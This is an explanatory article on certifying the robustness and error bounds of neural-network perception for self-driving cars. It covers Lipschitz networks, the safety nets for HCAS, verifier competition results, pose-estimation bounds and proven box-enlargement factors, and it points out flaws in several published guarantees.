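Tsuzuku and colleagues (2018) proved this bound in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. For a target radius c, the margin must be at least √2·c·L. During training, they added this amount to the score of every wrong class, so the right class had to outscore the others by at least that much (*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, 2026).

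A large margin alone does not show that a network is stable. If an engineer multiplies all the scores by ten, the margin grows from 1.4 to 14, but L also grows tenfold and the radius stays at 0.99. The engineer therefore also needs to know L. *LiST* (2026) notes that computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for large networks in general. However, a safe upper limit is enough, and an engineer can build one into the network. For a chain of layers, L is at most the product of the layers' constants. A ReLU has a constant of 1. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix has a constant equal to the matrix's largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input. Ten layers that each stretch by up to 2 give a limit of 1,024, which cuts the radius from 0.99 to about 0.001. Dividing each matrix by its largest singular value lowers the limit to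 1.

Such a network is correct by construction, because the limit on L holds whatever values the training finds. Computing the certificate takes only a single run of the network on the image (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*). For numerical outputs, a Lipschitz constant can help bound the error, as in the pose estimation of Santa Cruz and colleagues.

The limit reduces accuracy because it also rules out many functions that would fit the training data better. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), the main criticism of the approach is that it performs poorly on large datasets such as ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Researchers measure performance by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. By scaling to a billion parameters, *LipNeXt* beat earlier Lipschitz networks by 8% at ε = 1 and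 by 3% at ε = 36/255. Certified accuracy can underestimate how robust a network is, because the true radius can be larger than the certified one. Attacking the network and counting the images it still classifies correctly can overestimate robustness, and *LiST* uses the two figures to bracket the true value.

A radius of 1 is very small for road conditions, because a raindrop on the lens changes an image by far more. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. A change with a length of 0.99 could alter every value by about 0.65 of one brightness level on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or it could move one colour value in a single pixel from its minimum to almost its maximum.

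A larger certified radius is not always safer. A distant child who appears 16 pixels high and 6 wide covers 288 colour values. If the child's dark clothes differ from the dark wall behind by 5% of the brightness scale, the images with and without the child are only 0.05 × √288 ≈ 0.85 apart. A network that correctly outputs "no pedestrian" for the empty road with a certified radius of 1 must give the same output when the child is there, so the certificate guarantees that the network will miss the child. A network can classify both images correctly only if their certified radii add up to no more than 0.85.

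### When every input can be checked

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) presents a construction that gives the right output for every input it covers, which the other constructions don't. The paper applies it to HCAS, a simplified open-source system that tells a pilot whether to turn left or right to avoid another aircraft. A lookup table already contains the advice for each situation. The tables for the full-scale systems are too large for current aircraft computers, so researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce the advice in less memory. But a network makes mistakes, and a mistake could turn an aircraft towards the other one.

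HCAS consists of 40 subsystems, one for each combination of time to closest approach (eight values) and previous advice (five values). Each subsystem has three inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing and its relative heading. These take 32, 41 and 41 values, so each subsystem has 32 × 41 × 41 = 53,792 possible inputs.

Christensen and colleagues trained a network for each subsystem on all of these inputs, then compared its output with the original table at every one. They stored the correct advice for each mistake in a small lookup table, the safety net. In operation, the system uses the stored advice if the current input is in the safety net. Otherwise it uses the network's output, which the comparison has already shown to be correct. The combination therefore agrees with the original table on the whole grid however many mistakes the network makes, although more mistakes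 require a larger safety net.

The networks were right for 99.65% of inputs on average, so the safety nets need only about 190 entries per subsystem. VCAS, a companion system that advises pilots to climb or descend, has nine subsystems with about four million possible inputs each. Its networks were right for 97.77% of inputs.

Christensen and colleagues use the same inputs for training and testing. This is usually a poor way to train a network, because a network that memorises its training data may fail on new data. Here the network only has to compress a known table, so there are no new data.

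Christensen and colleagues report that the combined HCAS system occupies 4.76 MiB, almost a thousand times less than the 4 GiB that a table-based implementation of the full system would need. But the full system covers far more situations than HCAS, so the comparison overstates the savings. A plain array with one byte of advice for each of HCAS's 2.15 million grid points would take about 2.1 MiB, less than half the size of the system with networks. For VCAS, the array would take 35 MiB, compared with 223 MiB for the system with networks. Christensen and colleagues estimate that better encoding could reduce the 223 MiB to about 20, but packing two pieces of advice into each byte would reduce the array to 17. At this scale, the networks save no memory over storing the answers directly. They might at full scale, where the paper estimates about 1.2 billion states for each partition of the horizontal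 system, but this hasn't been tested in the paper.

The guarantee holds only at grid points, but real aircraft fly between them, so Christensen and colleagues map each actual situation to the nearest grid point. If the 41 bearings are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and the system can place the other aircraft up to 4.5 degrees from its true direction. At a distance of 10,000 feet, that is almost 800 feet sideways. They also describe an earlier design that avoided this gap. It divided the input space into 304,000 boxes and used verification tools to check that any advice the network could give within each box was consistent with the table. Boxes that the tools couldn't confirm went into the safety net. But that check covered only one time to closest approach and one pair of speeds.

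Full correctness was possible because the inputs formed a finite list and a table gave the right answer for each. A camera frame has 6.2 million colour values with 256 levels each, so there are too many possible frames to list (the number has about 15 million digits). Even with unlimited computing power, an engineer would still need to specify the right answer for each frame, which nobody can do. A Safety Net could suit a later stage of the car, such as a network that chooses a braking force from a few rounded values for speed, gap and closing speed. It would guarantee the intended braking force for the gap that perception reported, which may not be the actual gap.

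### Proving a property after training

A verifier is a program that takes a finished network, a set of inputs and a property of the outputs, then looks for either a proof or a counterexample. Most verifiers work by bound propagation, which is easiest to follow on a single neuron. Suppose the neuron receives two pixel values, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, and computes

z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 = 0.8.

The network then applies a ReLU, which turns negative values of z into zero. If each pixel can vary by 0.1, z can vary by at most 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5, so both z and the output lie between 0.3 and 1.3. If each pixel can vary by 0.2, z lies between −0.2 and 1.8, so the output lies between 0 and 1.8.

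The verifier passes these ranges from layer to layer until it reaches the scores. If the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is above the highest possible score for every other class, no allowed change to the pixels can alter the classification. Often the ranges are too wide to show this, because they don't account for neurons sharing inputs. If x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, interval arithmetic puts x₁ − x₁ between −0.2 and 0.2, although it is always zero.

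Better verifiers keep formulas instead of plain ranges. For z between −0.2 and 1.8, the ReLU's output is never more than 0.9z + 0.18. Since z is a formula in x₁ and x₂, later layers can cancel terms that occur twice. If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem into the case where z is positive and the case where it isn't. The ReLU is a straight line in each case, so the bounds become tighter. This method is called branch and bound, and the computation it needs grows quickly because 30 uncertain neurons can produce about a billion combinations.

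*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, resolved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The tool combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. Its results on five image benchmarks varied widely.

| Network | What may vary | Proved | Counterexample found | Unresolved |
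|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, a photo classifier with 138 million parameters | From one pixel to all pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | Pixel values, within a bound | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Indoor object classifiers | Camera position or angle | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Generator of vehicle images with a distance estimator | Distance and four scene settings | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | All pixel values, by up to 1 to 15 units | 0 | 36 | 9 |

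A proof is now possible even for a network with as many parameters as VGG16. The size of the allowed change matters at least as much as the number of parameters, and for the indoor classifiers that change is tiny. Ladner and colleagues give examples of 0.00025 degrees of rotation and 0.01 millimetres of camera movement, a distance that a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second.

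The object detector is closest to what a car needs, but it is a much reduced version of YOLOv2, an older detector, with a smaller network in place of most of the original. Its images measure 52 by 52 pixels, and a 1920 by 1080 frame has about 770 times as many pixels. The property to be verified is that at least one box still predicts the same object with sufficient confidence. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, this property doesn't limit how far the box may move, so it doesn't guarantee that the box contains the pedestrian. For a second YOLO-type network, four tools proved 11 properties and found counterexamples to 28, although only two input quantities could vary.

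The property defined with an image generator would be more useful to a braking controller. One network generates a picture of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and another estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier checks that the estimate stays within a range around the chosen distance. As with the simulator of Girard-Satabin and colleagues, this makes the property precise but covers only images that the generator can produce. Even with this restriction, verification yields more counterexamples than proofs.

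The traffic-sign result is the most discouraging. Two of the three classifiers recognise more than 95% of German signs in ordinary tests, yet the winning tool proved none of the 45 stability properties and disproved 36. The allowed changes are presumably in brightness levels out of 255, so many would be hard for a person to see. These networks round their internal values to plus or minus one to save computing power, so the result may not apply to other designs, but it shows that high test accuracy doesn't guarantee stability.

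Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for the winner and 94 for the tool in fourth place. ACT, which finished tenth, reported proofs for all 200 problems about vision transformers, a newer type of image network, while the winner reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed problems with easily found counterexamples, so a faulty tool could claim a proof there with little risk of being contradicted, though ACT's proofs may be sound. Stanley Bak and Doug Webbe built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding assistant, and it received no penalties for incorrect results.

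An assessor therefore needs evidence about the tool as well as the network. The organisers want verifiers to produce proofs that others can check, but call this a longer-term goal. Rounding is another difficulty, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while the network in the car computes with limited precision. Ladner and colleagues note that results very close to a boundary can change with the software that runs the network.

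### Consistent, stable and wrong

A network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image is perfectly stable, just as a detector that reports nothing breaks hardly any consistency rules. The network's Lipschitz constant is zero, its certified radius is unlimited, and a verifier could prove its robustness almost immediately.

Certified accuracy closes this loophole by counting only images for which the network is both stable and right. Ladner and colleagues list results for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, using networks trained to make proofs easier. One network classified 83.5% of the images correctly, but the verifier certified only 66.0% when each pixel value could change by up to two brightness levels. It ran out of time on another 6.6%, even with 1,000 seconds per image. A network trained for changes of up to eight levels classified 57.2% correctly, and the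 verifier certified 35.5%.

These figures also depend on labels, which a car on the road does not have. It can compute a certified radius for the current frame, but it cannot check whether the answer inside that radius is correct. A proof is more useful for extending a road test, where an annotator has labelled each frame. If the detector found the pedestrian in a recorded frame, the proof shows that it would also have found them in every frame within a small certified radius of that one.

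## Deriving an error bound from camera geometry

If a formula generates the test images, an engineer can test a network at selected points, prove how it behaves between them, and so bound its error in metres. Santa Cruz and colleagues do this for flat objects such as road signs. Their network estimates the camera's pose, which is its position (three numbers) and orientation (three angles) relative to the sign. A car could use the pose to work out how far it is from a stop sign.

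The engineer describes the sign's shape and derives a program that draws the sign as the camera would see it from any pose. A network learns to recover the pose from these drawings. The engineer then tests the network on a regular grid of poses and calculates a bound on its error for all the poses in between.

### Drawing the sign

A pinhole camera projects each point of the scene along a straight line through the lens. A point X metres to the right of the camera's axis and Z metres in front of it appears

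u = f·X/Z

pixels to the right of the image centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. The vertical position follows in the same way. Santa Cruz and colleagues use a camera with 640 by 480 pixels, each 0.015 millimetres wide, and an 8-millimetre lens, so f is 8/0.015 ≈ 533. A corner of a sign 0.2 metres to the right of the axis appears 107 pixels from the centre at a distance of 1 metre, and 71 pixels from it at 1.5 metres.

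The engineer describes the sign as a set of convex polygons with known corners. The program projects the corners and then decides which pixels lie inside each polygon. For every edge, it calculates a number whose sign shows on which side of the edge the pixel lies. The pixel is inside if none of these numbers a₁, …, aₙ has the opposite sign to another, which is true exactly when

|a₁| + … + |aₙ| = |a₁ + … + aₙ|.

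ReLU units can compute absolute values, because |a| = max(a, 0) + max(−a, 0), so the program can be written as a neural network. Its parameters come from the camera's data sheet and the sign's dimensions rather than from training. Santa Cruz and colleagues call this network a geometric generative model. It outputs an image in which every pixel is either 1 or 0.

They acknowledge that an ordinary graphics program could draw the same pictures, but they chose a network because it suits the later proofs. Their slow-vehicle sign has two polygons with nine corners in total, and the generator draws about 287 images of it per second, or about a million an hour. Runway markings with 19 polygons take about nine times as long.

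### From tests on a grid to a bound

The second network, the encoder, takes an image and returns a pose. During training, the generator draws the sign from random poses, and the training procedure reduces the difference between the pose that went into the generator and the pose that comes out of the encoder. Afterwards, the engineer tests the encoder on the grid. Santa Cruz and colleagues then claim that, for every pose in the operating region, the error is at most

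(δ + η)(L_dec·L_enc + 1) + ε.

The symbols have these meanings:

- ε is the largest error in the grid test.
- η is the spacing of the grid.
- L_dec is the Lipschitz constant of the generator.
- L_enc is the Lipschitz constant of the encoder.
- δ is the ambiguity, the greatest possible distance between two poses that produce the same image.

To see where the bound comes from, let p be the true pose, q a grid pose no more than η away, G the generator and E the encoder. The error at p can't exceed the sum of three steps that lead from the estimate back to the truth:

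‖E(G(p)) − p‖ ≤ ‖E(G(p)) − E(G(q))‖ + ‖E(G(q)) − q‖ + ‖q − p‖.

The images of p and q differ by at most L_dec·η, so the two estimates in the first term differ by at most L_enc·L_dec·η. The middle term is an error from the grid test, so it is at most ε, and the last term is at most η. The three terms therefore sum to at most η(L_dec·L_enc + 1) + ε. Santa Cruz and colleagues add δ to η to allow for poses that share an image, but the proof works without it.

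Real images also contain pixels that differ from the ideal drawing. If there are at most n̄² of them, the distance between the two images is at most n̄, and the bound grows by L_enc·n̄. If a leaf covered 2,000 pixels of the sign, n̄ would have to be about 45.

Unlike the usual test statistics, this bound would apply to every pose, including those in neither the training data nor the test data. The guarantee depends on conditions that include valid values for the two Lipschitz constants.

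### The result for a slow-vehicle sign

Santa Cruz and colleagues work out the bound for a slow-vehicle sign at distances of 350 to 1,500 millimetres. The grid spacing is 50 millimetres and the largest position error on the grid is 375.4 millimetres. They set L_dec to 1, L_enc to 0.1651 and δ to 0, which gives

50 × (1 × 0.1651 + 1) + 375.4 ≈ 434 millimetres.

The bound on orientation is 21.8 degrees. A car with a heading error of that size would drift 40 centimetres sideways for every metre it drove forward.

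These bounds are loose. At the near end of the range, the 434-millimetre bound is more than the distance to the sign. A program that ignored the image and always answered 925 millimetres, the middle of the range, would never be wrong by more than 575 millimetres. A finer grid would barely tighten the bounds, because the test error ε accounts for 87% of the total. Halving the spacing would remove only 29 millimetres and require 2⁶ = 64 times as many tests, because a pose has six dimensions.

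Santa Cruz and colleagues also compare the encoder with five classical pose estimators. Four match points in the image to points on the known shape and solve for the pose. The fifth, homography decomposition, estimates the pose from the overall distortion of the flat shape.

| Method | Sign: poses resolved | Sign: median position error | Runway: poses resolved | Runway: largest rotation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
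| Encoder | 100% | 57.3 mm | 100% | 17.8° |
| Four point-matching methods | 70.3–85.9% | 3.7 mm for the best | 49.2–93.9% | 21.5–31.9° |
| Homography decomposition | 11.4% | not comparable | 0% | none |

On a typical image, the best classical method is about 15 times as accurate as the encoder. This comparison somewhat overstates the classical methods' advantage, because their medians exclude the poses they failed to resolve. The answers they do return can also be far off. One method had a median position error of 22.9 millimetres on the runway markings and a maximum of 1,419.

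Still, when a method returns no pose, the car can detect the failure. The encoder always returns a pose, and its output does not show whether the error is 50 millimetres or 375.

### A generator without a Lipschitz constant

The value L_dec = 1 is a serious problem. Santa Cruz and colleagues state it without deriving it, and no finite value can be right for a generator whose pixels are all 0 or 1.

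Two such images are either identical or at least 1 apart, because different images differ in at least one whole pixel. A pixel at the edge of the sign flips from 0 to 1 at some exact camera position, and an arbitrarily small movement across that position changes the image by 1, so no finite L_dec can hold. For example, if L_dec were 1 per millimetre, moving the camera by half a millimetre could change the image by at most 0.5, so it couldn't change the image at all. Moving the camera from 350 to 1,500 millimetres in half-millimetre steps would then leave the image unchanged, although the sign actually appears more than four times as wide from 350 millimetres as from 1,500. A larger constant fails in the same way with smaller steps.

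The paper describes the generator as a "quantization operator", which turns continuous poses into a finite number of images, but then assumes that the generator is Lipschitz continuous. A later proof, for a procedure that detects whether the sign is present, relies on the same false step when it argues that poses closer together than 1/L_dec produce identical images. As stated, the error theorem therefore applies only to a camera whose image never changes.

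The published numbers are also inconsistent. If L_dec·L_enc is 0.1651, then moving the camera straight back by 1,150 millimetres, from one end of the range to the other, can change the estimate by at most 0.1651 × 1,150 ≈ 190 millimetres. The true distance changes by 1,150 millimetres, so the error at one end or the other must be at least (1,150 − 190)/2 = 480 millimetres, which is more than the bound of 434 millimetres.

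Santa Cruz and colleagues report that all errors on synthetic images stayed within the bound, so the 480-millimetre figure more likely comes from too small a product than from real errors in the encoder. The product would have to be at least 1 − 2 × 375.4/1,150 ≈ 0.35 to keep every error below 375.4 millimetres over this range. An assessor can apply this check to any similar certificate, since it needs only the range, the test error and the claimed constants.

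By the same arithmetic, limiting the Lipschitz constant can reduce accuracy. An encoder whose error never exceeds 50 millimetres over this range needs a product of at least 0.91. If training limits the constant so that the product falls below this value, the estimates bunch together in the middle of the range and ε grows. A looser limit could therefore give a tighter bound. With a spacing of 50 millimetres, raising the product from 0.17 to 2 would add about 92 millimetres to the first part of the formula, but the bound would still be tighter if this allowed ε to fall by 200 millimetres.

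Santa Cruz and colleagues also use the same number, 0.1651, for both millimetres and degrees, although a movement of 50 millimetres and a turn of a few degrees change the image by different amounts. A pose between grid points usually differs from the nearest grid point in both position and orientation, so a bound on the position error must account for how both change the image.

An engineer could probably repair the proof by replacing L_dec·η with a direct bound on how much the images of neighbouring poses can differ. The projected corners move smoothly even though the pixels flip, so it should be possible to calculate how far each edge can move between grid poses and count the pixels it could cross.

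Some of the necessary methods already exist. *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023) divides an aircraft's possible states into cells and calculates which pixels the runway can occupy from anywhere in a cell. It also describes earlier work on image-invariant regions, which are sets of poses from which the camera image is identical. An engineer with a complete list of those regions would not need L_dec, because the error anywhere in a region could not exceed the error at one tested pose in it plus the region's diameter. Santa Cruz and Shoukry criticise the earlier work because it handles only simple scenes made of triangles, but a road sign is such a scene. However, the list of regions might be extremely long.

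### Conditions on a real road

Even with a repaired proof, the guarantee would hold only when the whole sign is in view. The camera described above captures a strip 1.2·Z wide at distance Z. If a stop sign 0.75 metres wide stands 3 metres to the right of the camera's axis, its outer edge leaves the image when the car is 5.6 metres away. The guarantee therefore ends just before the car reaches the place where it has to stop.

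Distance is also hard to estimate when the sign is far away. Santa Cruz and colleagues estimate the ambiguity δ as zero from the poses on their grid, but explain that it can't be exactly zero because poses that differ by less than a pixel give the same image. The bound still holds, since its proof doesn't use δ, but the ambiguity limits how accurate any estimator can be. At 1 metre the stop sign is 400 pixels wide, and one pixel of width corresponds to 2.5 millimetres of distance. At 50 metres it is 8 pixels wide, and one pixel corresponds to about 6 metres, while the braking controller in the earlier example could tolerate an error of only 3 metres. A test at 350 to 1,500 millimetres is therefore weak evidence about driving, where the car needs to know the distance from much farther away.

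Symmetry can create much larger ambiguities. If a shape looks the same after a half turn, no estimator can distinguish the two orientations, so Santa Cruz and colleagues exclude such orientations from the operating region. Someone then has to ensure that the car never encounters the sign in an excluded orientation.

The sign must also be the size the engineer entered. American stop signs come in more than one standard size, including 30 and 36 inches. If the generator is set to 36 inches and the actual sign measures 30, the image from 25 metres matches the ideal image of a 36-inch sign from 30 metres. The encoder would then overestimate the distance by 5 metres, even with every pixel within the noise limit.

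That limit has to cover every other difference between the photograph and the drawing: dirt, shadows, a bent corner, and errors in converting the camera's output to black and white. Misalignment alone can require a large limit. Santa Cruz and colleagues report deviations of up to about 3 pixels at the sign's corners at full resolution. A 3-pixel shift along a 1,000-pixel outline could change 3,000 pixels, which requires an n̄ of about 55.

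Trees, poles and other signs need separate treatment because they can fill most of the image. Santa Cruz and colleagues divide the possible poses into cells. For each cell, they compute a mask of all the pixels that the sign could occupy from a pose in that cell, and they erase everything outside the mask before looking for the sign. The guarantee now assumes that any clutter left inside the correct mask stays within the noise limit. If the mask removes all clutter, the method returns a single pose. Otherwise it may return several candidates, and the theorem guarantees only that one of them is within the bound. The planner would then have to choose a manoeuvre that is safe for all of them.

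Larger cells require fewer masks, but each mask includes more of the background. The earlier mistake also affects the masks, because the method builds them from poses sampled at a spacing below 1/L_dec. If the sign covers a pixel only at poses between two samples, the mask may omit that pixel and cut off part of the sign.

Santa Cruz and colleagues tried the masks on real images of scaled-down runway markings. They recorded 1,320 frames, about 53 seconds, with an event camera, which registers changes in brightness at each pixel. They divided the camera poses into 27 cells. Height and distance each varied by 20 centimetres and pitch by about 11 degrees, while the sideways position stayed fixed. The paper shows twelve frames in which the masks removed the clutter and the errors were within the bound. This reasonably demonstrates that the method can run on a real camera, but the test covers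 a very small part of the range of poses a car would need.

A desktop graphics processor ran the encoder on all 27 masked images in about 4 milliseconds, and the camera delivers a frame every 40 milliseconds, so speed is not the obstacle.

### Signs, pedestrians and learned generators

Signs and road markings suit this method because they are made to published dimensions. They are also flat and rigid, so six numbers describe their position and orientation relative to the camera. An assessor can measure a sign with a ruler and check the camera's calibration. A licence plate has some of the same advantages, so a similar method might bound the distance to the car ahead.

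A pedestrian has no fixed outline. Arms and legs move, coats hang differently, and a pushchair or an umbrella changes the shape. If an engineer described a body with just ten joint angles and tested ten values of each, the grid would need ten billion times as many poses as the grid for a sign, and it would still cover only one person in one set of clothes. Measuring pedestrians in advance would not help, because the car has to detect people nobody has measured.

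*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) trains the generator instead of deriving it, for an aircraft taxiing on a runway. The generator is half of a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. It takes the aircraft's position and some extra numbers that account for other variation in the scene, and produces a low-resolution image of the runway. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network with only a few inputs, which existing verification methods can handle. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes this arrangement as the state of the art and notes that there is no established way to model the range of real images mathematically. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) uses a geometric camera model in place of the trained generator,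 joined to a controller that lands an aircraft.

A learned generator can imitate worn paint and shadows, which the geometric model treats as noise, and in principle it could also generate pedestrians. But a proof that uses it has the same limit as one that uses a simulator. The 2021 work on taxiing compares generators using a recall score, which measures how well each one covers the real images. This score is empirical, so the proof still depends on a statistical estimate of how well the generated images match the real ones.

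## Enlarging detected boxes by a proven margin

A box can cover a pedestrian even though pedestrians have no fixed shape that an engineer could program into a generator. If a network finds a pedestrian but puts the box slightly in the wrong place, a larger box around the same point will usually cover the whole person. A safety post-processor therefore enlarges each box from the detector by a set factor before passing it to the planner. Engineers can add it to any detector without retraining the network. They have to choose a factor large enough that the boxes cover the people the network has found, but small enough that the car can still drive.

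### The largest error in the training data

Cheng and colleagues choose the enlargement factors by comparing the predicted boxes with the labels in every training image. If part of a label sticks out of its predicted box, they calculate the smallest enlargement that would cover it. In their illustration, one box must become 1.9 times as wide, another must become 1.8 times as wide and 1.2 times as high, and a third can stay as it is. The post-processor stores the largest factors, 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height, and applies both to every box while the car drives.

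This rule covers the label of every pedestrian that the network found in the training data. Extending the claim to the road requires another assumption, that any relation between the network's boxes and the scene that holds throughout the training data also holds throughout the ODD. Cheng and colleagues wrote this assumption as a logical formula and describe it as an extremely strong condition. It would mean, for example, that a network that finds every pedestrian in its training images also finds every pedestrian on the road. The assumption is especially doubtful for box errors, because the network learned from the training images and probably fits them better than new ones.

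### The worst case for a given overlap

Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, replace the measurement with a proof. IoU does not show whether a particular box is safe, but a minimum IoU does limit how far a label can stick out. Their theorem assumes that the IoU of the predicted box and the label is at least α. Enlarging the predicted box about its centre by

k = (2 − α)/α

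in both width and height then always covers the label. For α = 0.5, k is 3.

A one-sided error shows why the factor has to be so large. If a label is 40 pixels wide and the predicted box covers exactly its left half, the IoU is 0.5 and the centre of the box is 30 pixels from the label's right edge. To reach that edge, half the width of the box must grow from 10 pixels to 30, which is a factor of 3. In general, if the label has width l and the box covers a share α of it from one side, half the width must grow from αl/2 to l − αl/2, which is a factor of (2 − α)/α. No smaller factor can therefore work for every box with an IoU of at least α.

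Schuster and colleagues also have to show that no other arrangement of the two boxes is worse. Let I be the rectangle where they overlap. The proof has four steps:

1. The IoU is the area of I divided by the area the boxes cover together, which is at least the area of the label. The label's area is therefore at most 1/α times the area of I.
2. Since I lies inside the label, the label is at least as wide and at least as high as I. If one of these ratios exceeded 1/α, the ratio of the areas would too. So the label is at most 1/α times as wide as I, and at most 1/α times as high.
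3. In the worst case, all the extra width is on one side. If I has width w, half its width must then grow from w/2 to w/2 + w(1/α − 1). This is a factor of 2/α − 1, which equals (2 − α)/α. The same holds for the height.
4. The post-processor enlarges the predicted box rather than I. But the predicted box contains I, and it still does after both grow by the same factor, because the difference between their half-widths increases while their centres stay where they are. The enlarged box therefore contains the enlarged I, which contains the label.

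The proof doesn't depend on the network or the training data, so it holds for any detector and any scene in which the IoU is at least α. Whether a real detector meets that condition has to be tested.

The drawback of the guarantee is the size of the enlarged boxes, since a factor of 3 multiplies a box's area by nine. A label can't need the full factor in both directions, because its area is at most twice that of I. But the post-processor has no information about which direction is short, so it has to enlarge both.

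### Counting the planner's buffer

Planners usually keep some distance from every box anyway, and this buffer can do part of the work. Suppose the planner adds a buffer X on each side of a box whose physical width is W. Schuster and colleagues require that

k′ + 2X/W ≥ k,

where k′ is the factor that the post-processor still has to apply. A fixed buffer is a smaller share of a wide object, so k′ depends on the widest object of the class. They take a maximum length of 7 metres and a maximum width of 2.5 metres for a car under German traffic law. Seen at the angle that shows its full diagonal, such a car is 743 centimetres wide. With a buffer of 50 centimetres and α = 0.5, k′ = 3 − 100/743 ≈ 2.87. The buffer hardly helps.

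The buffer helps slightly more than this calculation suggests. W in the inequality is the width of the predicted box, but Schuster and colleagues insert the width of the car. A box needs the full factor of 3 only if it covers just half the car, and such a box is at most 372 centimetres wide. The buffer then reduces the required factor by 100/372 ≈ 0.27, to 2.73. Wider boxes on the same car need less enlargement, and the buffer and this factor together still cover the car.

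A better detector reduces the factor much more. If the IoU is always at least 0.9, k is 1.22, and a buffer of 82 centimetres covers every car even if the post-processor doesn't enlarge the boxes.

### Measured errors and the six-sigma margin

To see how often the worst case occurs, Schuster and colleagues trained YOLOv5s, a small object detector, on 820 images from the driving simulator CARLA and set aside another 208 for testing. On the training images, they measured how much wider each predicted car box had to be to cover its label.

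| Minimum IoU (α) | Worst-case factor | Largest measured | Mean measured | Mean plus six standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19.000 | 4.400 | 1.083 | 2.141 |
| 0.5 | 3.000 | 2.261 | 1.075 | 1.780 |
| 0.7 | 1.857 | 1.588 | 1.057 | 1.524 |
| 0.8 | 1.500 | 1.444 | 1.044 | 1.389 |
| 0.9 | 1.222 | 1.128 | 1.023 | 1.202 |

Most boxes need hardly any enlargement. At α = 0.5 the mean factor is 1.075, so a factor of 3 is far more than a typical car requires. An alternative is to use the mean plus six standard deviations, which would be exceeded only about once in a billion times if the required factors were normally distributed.

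These factors can't fall below 1, most are close to 1, and a few are much larger, so they don't follow a bell curve. At α = 0.5 the standard deviation is 0.118, and the largest measured factor, 2.261, is about ten standard deviations above the mean. A post-processor set to the six-sigma value of 1.780 would have failed to cover that car, even though it was in the data used to set the margin. The full results cover minimum IoUs from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and the six-sigma margin is smaller than the largest measured factor at every level except 0.9.

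Schuster and colleagues mention Chebyshev's inequality, which does apply to any distribution. If the measured mean and standard deviation are the true ones, it limits the probability of a value more than six standard deviations from the mean to 1/36, or 2.78%. A limit of one car in 36 is much weaker than one in a billion.

The first row of the table also shows that the theorem's assumption failed in this experiment for α = 0.5. At least one box with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.2 had to be enlarged by a factor of 4.4 to cover its label, so a threefold enlargement would not have been enough. The box may have belonged to a neighbouring car and only overlapped the label, but then the network may have missed the labelled car altogether. Schuster and colleagues do not report enlargement factors for the 208 test images, which would have been a fairer check of the stored maximum.

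### Misses, labels, distance and braking

The most serious gap is missed detections, because the post-processor has nothing to enlarge if the network reports no box for a pedestrian. Requiring an IoU of at least 0.5 for every pedestrian would close this gap in theory, but that amounts to requiring 100% recall at the usual test threshold. Schuster and colleagues leave missed and false detections to later work.

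The detector itself can also discard a box. Most detectors first produce many overlapping boxes for each object. Non-max suppression then keeps the box with the highest confidence score and removes others that overlap it heavily. Cheng pointed out in *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (2020) that this step can remove an enlarged box that contains the whole object and keep a higher-scoring neighbour that doesn't. He proposed replacing it with non-max-inclusion, which keeps a containing box in the list. An engineer who keeps ordinary suppression should put the post-processor after it and apply the theorem only to the boxes that remain.

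Labels that are too small are easier to allow for. The theorem guarantees only that the enlarged box contains the label, which may cut off an arm or a bag. Suppose an audit shows that pedestrians never extend beyond their labels by more than 5% of the label's width or height on any side. Enlarging every label by a factor of 1.1 would then cover the whole person. By the fourth step of the proof, a box that contains the label still contains it after both grow by 1.1, so enlarging the detected box by a total factor of 3 × 1.1 = 3.3 is enough to cover the person. This doesn't help with a pedestrian who has no label.

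The theorem applies to rectangles in the image, so it does not limit errors in estimated distance. Suppose the car estimates distance from the height of the box, and the box covers only the upper half of a pedestrian 15 metres away. The IoU is 0.5, as the theorem requires, but a pedestrian who appears half as tall seems twice as far away, so the car puts them at 30 metres. That is an error of 15 metres, and the braking controller in the earlier example could tolerate only 3. Using the enlarged box instead can make a pedestrian seem too close. If the original box was accurate, a box three times as high makes a pedestrian at 60 metres appear to be at 20, and the car brakes unnecessarily.

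Enlarged boxes can cause unnecessary braking even when the distance is right. Suppose two cars, each 1.8 metres wide, drive in the middle of neighbouring lanes that are 3.5 metres wide. Tripling an accurate box around one car makes it 5.4 metres wide, so it reaches 10 centimetres into the space the other car occupies. A planner that never enters a box could not overtake. The detected box may also be too wide, since an IoU of 0.5 allows a box twice as wide as the car. Tripling that box would make it 10.8 metres wide, or about three lanes.

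An engineer can instead start from the required clearance and calculate the IoU the detector needs. To leave half a metre between the enlarged box and the passing car, the enlargement factor k must be at most 2.33. Solving the theorem's formula for the guaranteed IoU, α, gives α = 2/(1 + k), so the detector must guarantee an IoU of at least 0.6, and its boxes must not be too wide before they are enlarged. This requirement is more useful than the customary IoU threshold of 0.5.

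### A margin with a stated failure rate

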